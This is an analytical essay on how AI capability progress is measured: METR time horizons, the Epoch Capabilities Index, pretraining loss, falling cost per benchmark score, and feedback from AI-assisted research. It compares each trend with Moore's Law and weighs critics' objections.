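An AI model's capability is harder to measure than the compute that goes into it. Researchers can count the transistors on a chip, but to measure an ability they first have to construct a scale. Three such scales now have several years of data. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, and log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text or code. Models have improved greatly on all three since 2022, but the pace of improvement has changed on each, at different times.

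### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in the Indian Express, introduces the chart by comparing it with Moore's Law. The chart measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results.

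The agent usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the change from one to the other:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the agent succeeds at 20% of tasks that are four times as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks that are a quarter as long as its horizon.

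An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster than they do. Its chance of success varies from task to task, even among tasks of similar length. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

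### Why the doubling time keeps changing

METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised the task set, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks.

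| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised January 2026 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report | New, harder tasks | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

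Even the slowest of these rates is far above the 1.4-fold a year of Moore's Law. But an exponential trend should have the same doubling time wherever the data begin, and METR's doubling time gets shorter when it drops the older models. With the revised tasks, the trend since 2024 is more than twice as steep as the trend since 2019. This is the opposite of Tuomi's complaint about chips, which was that their doubling time got longer.

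The choice of tasks affects the measured trend almost as much as the choice of years. For models since 2023, the January revision cut the doubling time by a fifth, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the revised set measures a slightly different trend. Because the tasks differed, the increase from the 89 days reported in January to the 3.6 months reported in November isn't good evidence that progress slowed.

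The horizons measured for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If horizons double every 131 days, that 13-fold range equals about 16 months of progress. The interval is so wide because the 50% point is hard to locate when a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks it used in November raised that limit, and the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

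### One score from many benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem, because models go from failing most questions to answering nearly all of them within a few years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by linking many benchmarks. If two models took one test and the better of them took a harder test with a third model, all three can go on the same scale.

The index gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

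expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the whole table of results. Neither zero nor the size of a point has a natural meaning, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, so the score had previously risen by about 7 points a year. OpenAI's version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

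The newest models are above the trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and a year later Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. The best score rose 20 points in that year instead of the 14 expected from the trend, which puts the best models about five months ahead of it. But the uncertainty interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score was nearly seven points wide, equal to half a year of progress, so one year of faster gains is only weak evidence that the trend has become steeper.

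The trend for the best models also combines companies with different histories. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist plotted each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's line was fairly straight before and after its break. OpenAI's acceleration took it into the lead, so the 2024 break in the overall record mostly reflects that acceleration. On this account, the record is less like one exponential than a series of company trends, each becoming visible when that company leads. Chip density also rose in waves, but those waves added up to a steady trend over decades. The ECI record is too short to test whether the company trends do the same.

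### Three years in which the loss hardly moved

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexity figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws. OpenAI calculates it on part of its own code that the models haven't seen, after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, then GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance and GPT-4 gave it a 40% chance. The OpenAI model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

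In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The first of those rates is an average that describes hardly any part of the period. At 0.022 a year, log-perplexity would have fallen by about 0.07 between the end of 2022 and February 2026. It fell by 0.08 just from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The record is better described as a steep fall, a long plateau and another steep fall.

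Models became far more capable during the plateau. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic and led the 2020 study of scaling laws, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this kind of loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used to compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the ECI.

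| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This training makes a model much better at solving problems but no better at predicting the next token. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had almost the same prediction loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

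Part of the plateau could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz suggests that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, an equally good model would have 5% more loss per token, or 0.96 instead of 0.91, which could hide a small real improvement. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord finds the shape of the whole graph suspicious, though Mowshowitz himself doubts that measurement explains it. The token change doesn't affect the reinforcement learning results, because GPT-4o already used the new method and o1 still scored 15 points higher with the same loss.

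It isn't clear yet whether the steep line since February 2026 is a new trend or a one-time jump. OpenAI credits it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, while the forum user gw thinks two years of delayed work arrived at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026).

### What counts as exponential

Whether these gains are exponential depends on the unit. Moore's Law counts transistors, so doubling has a clear meaning. A model with a two-hour time horizon can do longer tasks than one with a one-hour horizon, but nobody has shown that it is twice as capable. METR could equally well have used the logarithm of the time horizon as its measure, and the same progress would then be linear.

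In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam relays a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth in the time horizon. The same models therefore improved by a constant number of points on the ECI and by a constant percentage on the time horizon. Dividing 14 by a score of 154 doesn't give a meaningful growth rate of 9% a year, because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale.

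Under the ECI formula, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in those odds. A different formula could turn the straight line into a curve.

Log-perplexity can't reach its natural zero, because code is partly unpredictable. Falling at 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would get there in under five years, so the decline has to slow before then. Expressing progress as a percentage requires subtracting the unpredictable part, or floor, whose size OpenAI says it doesn't know. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.5, and 71% if it is 0.7. OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so a flattening curve wouldn't necessarily mean that progress in ability had slowed.

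A change of unit can also create or remove an acceleration, so it helps to check whether different scales show one. Epoch AI finds that ECI growth sped up in April 2024 and that time-horizon growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. Log-perplexity didn't speed up until February 2026. In a separate analysis that tested rival curves on data they hadn't been fitted to, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It warns that the tests are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The ECI and the time horizon therefore partly measure the same kind of work, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence of an acceleration.

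The evidence for steady percentage growth is therefore weaker for AI than for chips. For transistor counts or cost per calculation, a steady percentage change is a fact about the technology, but on the AI capability scales it is partly a result of how researchers built them. The claim that AI has improved quickly is easier to defend. In under three years, the best models went from tasks that take people a few minutes to tasks that take most of a working day, which is a very large change on any reasonable scale.

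### Objections to METR's chart

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects mainly to the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks. He calculates that the original chart relied on 286 successful attempts for 97 of its tasks, or about three people per task. METR found most of these people through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more, although it also paid bonuses for speed.

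These are good reasons to doubt the length of any particular horizon, but they matter less for the doubling time. If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice too long but would still double at the same rate. The doubling time is wrong only if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but 50% too long for eight-hour ones. If the measured horizon rose from one hour to eight, the true horizon would have reached only 5.3 hours. That is 2.4 doublings instead of three, so a measured doubling time of 131 days should have been 163. METR can't rule this out, because it has timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its revised set and estimated the rest.

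Witkin also notes that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original set, have published solutions. Models may have memorised some of these solutions. If newer models have memorised more of them, the results would overstate progress as well as ability.

METR also accepts his objection that its tasks are tidier than real work. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, they rarely involve working with others, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. On the messier half of the original tasks, no model tested by early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several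 orders of magnitude.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that success half the time is too low a standard. He was responding to METR's measurement of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which some readers took to mean that AI had exceeded what the chart could measure. He pointed out that much of the task set was still unsolved at 80% or 95% reliability. METR answers this kind of criticism by saying that the 80% horizon is shorter but has grown at a very similar rate. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

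Marcus also warns against what he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doing so until it leaves for college. He is right that the doubling has to end, but his argument doesn't show when, and the best public models have since reached 27 hours on harder tasks. METR's data don't show when either. METR found that an exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it doesn't fit a logistic curve because growth hasn't slowed. Sandberg and colleagues showed that data from before growth slows contain almost no information about the ceiling.

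### Results on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Putting these percentages into METR's formula gives a rough time horizon. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

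| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The same four percentages give a fast or slow trend depending on which success rate is used to measure it. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so b fell from about 1 to 0.66, meaning that success now declines more gradually as tasks get longer. As a result, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time changed a lot, while the length for 80% hardly changed. The 80% row is less reliable because it extrapolates to 15-minute tasks from a curve fitted to tasks of over two hours.

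Naam reached a similar result from OpenAI's fuller data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He concludes that the chart is badly misleading about real work and that the gap is widening.

The gap is real, but some of it comes from comparing different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and according to Naam, a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, that difference in speed could account for most of a 33-fold gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. Naam's claim that the gap is widening also depends on using an 80% success rate. At 50%, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled about every five months, which is slower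 than METR's 3.6 months but several times faster than Moore's Law.

The average combines kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate. If researchers gave better agents harder problems of the same length, the rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement.

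Research without a checkable answer is harder still for AI agents. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test built on two unpublished papers. The researchers gave agents the main question from each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data, and stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But neither METR's tasks nor a benchmark score would have revealed these failures, because neither tests how well agents decide what to work on.

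### Projecting a short record

METR's revised figures include six leading models with known release dates. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the variance of the forecast error, K² × (τ + τ²/m), shows how much forecasting a record this short can support. Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data, and K is the yearly noise in the logarithm of the measured quantity.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
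|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

The horizon grew 91-fold in 2.7 years, an average of 1.67 a year on the logarithmic scale, or a doubling every five months. Growth was very uneven, with almost none in the first 14 months and a 12-fold increase in the next nine. After adjusting for the unequal gaps between releases, the noise, K, is about 1.2, compared with 0.15 for solar panels. Farmer and Lafond's average relationship between speed of improvement and noise would give a K of about 1.3, though none of their technologies improved nearly this fast.

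For a forecast one year ahead, the error variance is 1.44 × (1 + 1/2.7), or 1.97. Its square root is 1.4, and e^1.4 is about 4, so the true value should be within a factor of four of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| Forecast made in November 2025 for | Central forecast | Typical error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 28 hours | Factor of 4 | 7 to 110 hours |
| November 2027 | 150 hours | Factor of 9 | 16 to 1,400 hours |
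| November 2030 | 11 working years | Factor of 90 | 6 working weeks to 1,000 working years |

The forecast for 2026 almost exactly matches the 27 hours METR later reported. The match was partly luck, since anything from 7 to 110 hours would have been an ordinary result, and METR measured the 27 hours on different tasks. People who follow the field closely have found it hard to predict even a month ahead. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

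A one-year forecast that is off by a factor of four has a larger error than a typical ten-year forecast of DRAM prices based on 40 years of data. The error is less serious for AI because a factor of four is only about ten months of progress at this rate. Part of K also comes from errors in measuring individual models. These errors don't carry forward as a random walk assumes, so the true ranges may be somewhat narrower. But six models are too few to estimate K well, and the range for 2030 doesn't account for possible slower growth in spending on compute.

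## How fast a fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper

The price of a fixed level of AI performance is easier to compare with Moore's Law than a time horizon or an index score is. Those capability scales have partly arbitrary units, whereas 10 cents is always half of 20 cents. Moore's Law and Wright's law can also describe the cost of a product that stays roughly the same, such as a transistor or an aeroplane. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a test question answered with a given accuracy.

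### The cheapest model for each score

AI companies usually charge by the token, but token prices alone are misleading because some models use far more tokens than others. If one model costs half as much per token as another but uses ten times as many tokens, it costs five times as much to use. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, therefore measures the cost per question.

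The study covers five benchmarks, all with data from 2023 onwards. Two test mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath), one tests science (GPQA Diamond) and two consist of game puzzles, including chess. For each score on each benchmark, Roodman finds the cheapest model that could reach that score at a given date. The study also simulates token budgets, which limit how much a model can write, because a model that can score 90% might reach 75% for much less money.

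The result is the price for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that real customers save less because they don't switch constantly.

On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in cost, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Scores are adjusted so that guessing, which gets a quarter of these multiple-choice questions right, counts as 0%. A score of 75% therefore means answering 81.25% correctly.

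This is an unusually fast case. Across the five benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 7.9% of the original price remains (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, the price would fall 47-fold in 18 months, rather than 725-fold. Prices fell faster in mathematics, by 50 to 52% a quarter, than in the game puzzles, by 39 to 43%.

### What "six times faster than compute" means

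Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing did, although 13 divided by 1.51, the yearly figure for computing, is almost nine. They compare logarithms, because price changes compound:

ln 13 ÷ ln 1.51 = 2.56 ÷ 0.41 = 6.2

Computing therefore took about six years to get as much cheaper as AI does in one. The ratio between the two price drops, by contrast, depends on the period measured. It is almost nine after one year but 74 after two, when AI would be 169 times cheaper and computing only 2.3 times cheaper.

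| Technology | Period | Fall in price per year | Time to become 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 1 year |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 4 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 6 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 17 years |
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 53 years |

At 47% a quarter, the price halves every 3.3 months. A doubling every 24 months, as in Moore's Law, is about seven times slower.

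Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973, before solar power became cheap. Newer data would probably not reduce AI's lead much. The graphics processors used for AI have since improved at about the pace in the table or a little more slowly. Solar panels have become about 12% cheaper a year, still some 20 times slower than AI.

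The difference in time span is a bigger problem, because the table compares three years of AI with decades of everything else, and fast and slow stretches average out over decades. In the late 1990s, microprocessor prices fell by 62% a year, or 2.6-fold. AI's rate is less than three times that, a much smaller lead than the table shows.

### Why the fall slows at each level

The price of a given score falls fastest right after a model first reaches that score.

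| Time since a model first reached the score | Fall per quarter | Fall per year at that rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| Two years | 32% | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| Average in the study | 47% | 13-fold | 3.3 months |

On a logarithmic scale, the price falls only a little over a third as fast after two years as it did before. Roodman and Bye describe the later rate as half the earlier one, which is true of the percentages. Pplware reports that the slowdown is clear in three of the five benchmarks.

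An average over many scores can hide this slowdown. Suppose the rate at which a score gets cheaper declines evenly on a logarithmic scale as the score ages, and a benchmark has one new score, one that is a year old and one that is two years old. Their prices fall by 66%, 52% and 32% per quarter, which averages 52% on that scale. A year later, all three prices are falling more slowly. But if models have reached a new, higher score and the oldest one has dropped out of the data, the average is 52% again. As long as models keep reaching new scores, the average can stay constant for years while the price of each score falls more and more slowly.

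The price of a fixed level of performance therefore does not fall at a constant rate, and a forecast based on the first few months would badly overstate the decline. If prices kept falling by 66% a quarter, a newly reached score would become 5,600 times cheaper in two years. If the quarterly decline slowed evenly to 32% over those two years, the score would become about 350 times cheaper. Even at 32% a quarter, prices fall 4.7-fold a year, more than four times as fast as Moore's Law.

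Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. They didn't test this, but *The Price of Progress* has some evidence for it. That paper separately measured price declines for open-weight models, which any hosting company can run, so no seller can charge much more than its costs for long. On science questions, prices fell 4.6-fold a year for open models and 5.3-fold for all models. On competition mathematics, they fell 4.7-fold for open models and 11.7-fold for all models. The rates for open models are almost the same as the 4.7-fold a year that Roodman found two years after a model first reaches a score, when any early premium should have gone. The estimates for open models have wide margins of error, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the underlying cost of running a model falls more slowly than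 13-fold a year.

Wright's law could also produce this slowdown. If customers take up a new capability quickly at first, cumulative production doubles often in the early months and less often later, so costs should fall quickly and then more slowly. To test this, we would need to know how many questions models had answered at each level of performance, but these studies compare prices with dates.

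### Why estimates differ so much

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Tokens from models that reach a score | About three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | A question, using the cheapest model | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A benchmark run, using the best-value models | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
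| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | 2.1-fold |

Epoch AI's earlier estimate used token prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. But reasoning models write far more tokens than older models, so the cost per answer fell less than the cost per token. The fastest falls in that study also came from its final year, so there was little time to see whether they would last.

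*The Price of Progress* multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens each model used. It kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then fitted an exponential trend to the prices, holding the score constant. Including the other models would have lowered the estimate considerably, for example from 11.7-fold to 7-fold in mathematics.

Its results are less precise than the headline range of 5- to 10-fold. The 90% interval is 2.4- to 11.5-fold for science and 5- to 26-fold for mathematics, so the mathematics result is compatible with Roodman's 16- to 19-fold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, is 4.7-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

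The paper also found that the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. This looks like the slowdown in Roodman's data, because models reached the low scores first. The price of high scores may also fall faster for technical reasons, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the high scores are always the recent ones.

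The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which found that AI prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. It uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following the same product from month to month, and by that method AI prices fell by only about 10% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, and *The Price of Progress* found just one proprietary model whose token price had changed. They release a better or cheaper model instead, and the agencies' method misses that improvement.

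Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices dropped. This seems to contradict Roodman, who also counts those tokens. The most likely explanation is that Roodman's buyer always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's data cover the whole market. The lowest price for adequate performance can fall very quickly even if a typical purchase costs as much as before.

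### The rising price of the best model

Even as a fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper, the highest available level gets more expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

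Some progress on benchmarks comes from spending more on each answer. Among the best-value models, the odds of answering a GPQA Diamond question correctly grew about 3.7-fold a year, but only twofold a year when the cost per question was held constant. The difference was smaller in mathematics and software. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that training costs for leading language models have also grown, by about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

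To see how the hourly cost of AI agents has changed, Ord divides the cost of a task by the time it would take a person. The hourly cost falls if agents complete longer tasks for the same total cost, and rises if the total cost grows faster than task length. Epoch AI replies that a high cost at the frontier may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability drops quickly. At Roodman's average rate, a task that costs $1,000 when a model first completes it would cost $77 a year later. This assumes that long tasks get cheaper as fast as exam questions do, which nobody has shown.

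### Subsidies, tuned models and the cost of checking

Falling prices don't prove that costs are falling, because AI companies may be selling below cost. Nils Lehr raised this possibility in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the trend, since a price that is always half of cost falls as fast as cost does. Only a growing subsidy would make costs seem to fall faster than they did. If companies charged twice their costs in 2023 and half their costs three years later, a price drop of about 2,200-fold would mean that costs fell about 550-fold, which is still about eightfold a year.

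MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* explains that when many companies host the same open model, competition should push its lowest price towards the cost of running it. A host could still sell at a loss to win customers, but it would be competing with rivals that offer the same model. The 4.6- and 4.7-fold yearly price falls for open models are therefore better evidence about costs than the price of any one company's flagship.

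Tuning models to benchmarks is harder to rule out. If developers train a small model on questions like those in a test, it can match a large model's score without being as useful for anything else. Zhu tested the possible effect by leaving out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price changed by 0.49 on the logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the 0.73 estimate. An error of that size would mean that Roodman's 13-fold estimate could be anywhere from 8- to 21-fold. Even the bottom of that range is well above Moore's Law, but the range is wide for a number that people may use in forecasts.

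The detailed measurements also start only in 2023, though Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence supports a similar rate back to November 2021. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't suit the price of a single score, whose decline slows within each level.

For many buyers, the price of the model's answer is only part of the total cost. Another commenter on the same article, Mira, distinguishes the price of thinking from the price of trust, which includes repeated attempts, software to check the output and a person to approve it. If a model gets 81% of questions right, the buyer doesn't know which 19% are wrong. If the answer costs $1 and checking it costs $10, a 13-fold fall in the price of the answer lowers the total from $11 to $10.08, or by 8%. Further falls can save at most another 8 cents unless checking gets cheaper too. Checking can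 get cheaper where a program can test the result, as in much of software and mathematics, but the time a person needs to read a contract or examine a patient doesn't fall 13-fold each year.

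## Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for new models, so each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Most technologies don't help with their own development in this way; a cheaper solar panel doesn't make the next one easier to design. If AI's contribution to its own development is large enough, progress will accelerate instead of continuing at a steady percentage rate. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason.

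### When feedback leads to acceleration

Suppose a fixed number of researchers work on a technology. Each doubling of its performance takes r times as much research as the one before, because they find the easy improvements first. Each doubling also makes the researchers s times as fast. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × r ÷ s

The table uses an r of 1.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

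| Gain in research speed per doubling (s) | Months taken by the first five doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 12, 18, 27, 41, 61 | slows quickly |
| 1.2 | 12, 15, 19, 23, 29 | slows |
| 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | exponential |
| 2 | 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 | accelerates |

In the last row, the total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings follow, so performance would become infinite after four years. That can't happen, so r would have to rise or s fall before then.

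Companies also hire people and buy equipment. If research effort from these sources grows at a continuous rate n, and r is larger than s, progress eventually settles at

doublings per year = n ÷ ln(r/s)

Progress is then exponential, and help from the technology raises the rate but doesn't make it keep rising. With r at 1.5, progress is 1.8 times as fast if s is 1.2 than if the technology gives no help. If a company starts improving its models twice as fast, that one change isn't enough to tell whether it has moved to a steeper exponential trend or passed the point where s exceeds r.

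### Why computers didn't accelerate Moore's Law

Chip engineers have used computers for decades to lay out circuits, simulate them and check them for mistakes. Nobody could draw a billion transistors by hand. Kurzweil expected this kind of help to shorten doubling times, but the doubling time for chips stayed the same or got longer.

The model offers a possible reason why computers didn't make Moore's Law accelerate, though they may well have made it faster than it would have been. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips grew 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 14% per doubling. Engineers were already using computers, so effort grew this much even with the computers' help. This means r was about 1.14 times s, and companies made up the difference with more researchers.

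Faster computers shortened chip design, but a wafer still spent months in the factory, and a new lithography machine took years to develop. AI research has fewer such delays because its product is software, but experiments still need chips, and the largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Because of these delays, a large gain in one part of the work produces a much smaller gain overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and improving algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

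If the pace of progress is proportional to engineering speed raised to a fixed power, these figures imply a power of 0.3 to 0.4. Engineers would then have to work six to ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, which is within that range. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a July note in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that eight times as much code plausibly means that each researcher gets a little more than twice as much done. By the same calculation, that would speed up overall progress by only about 30%.

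### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

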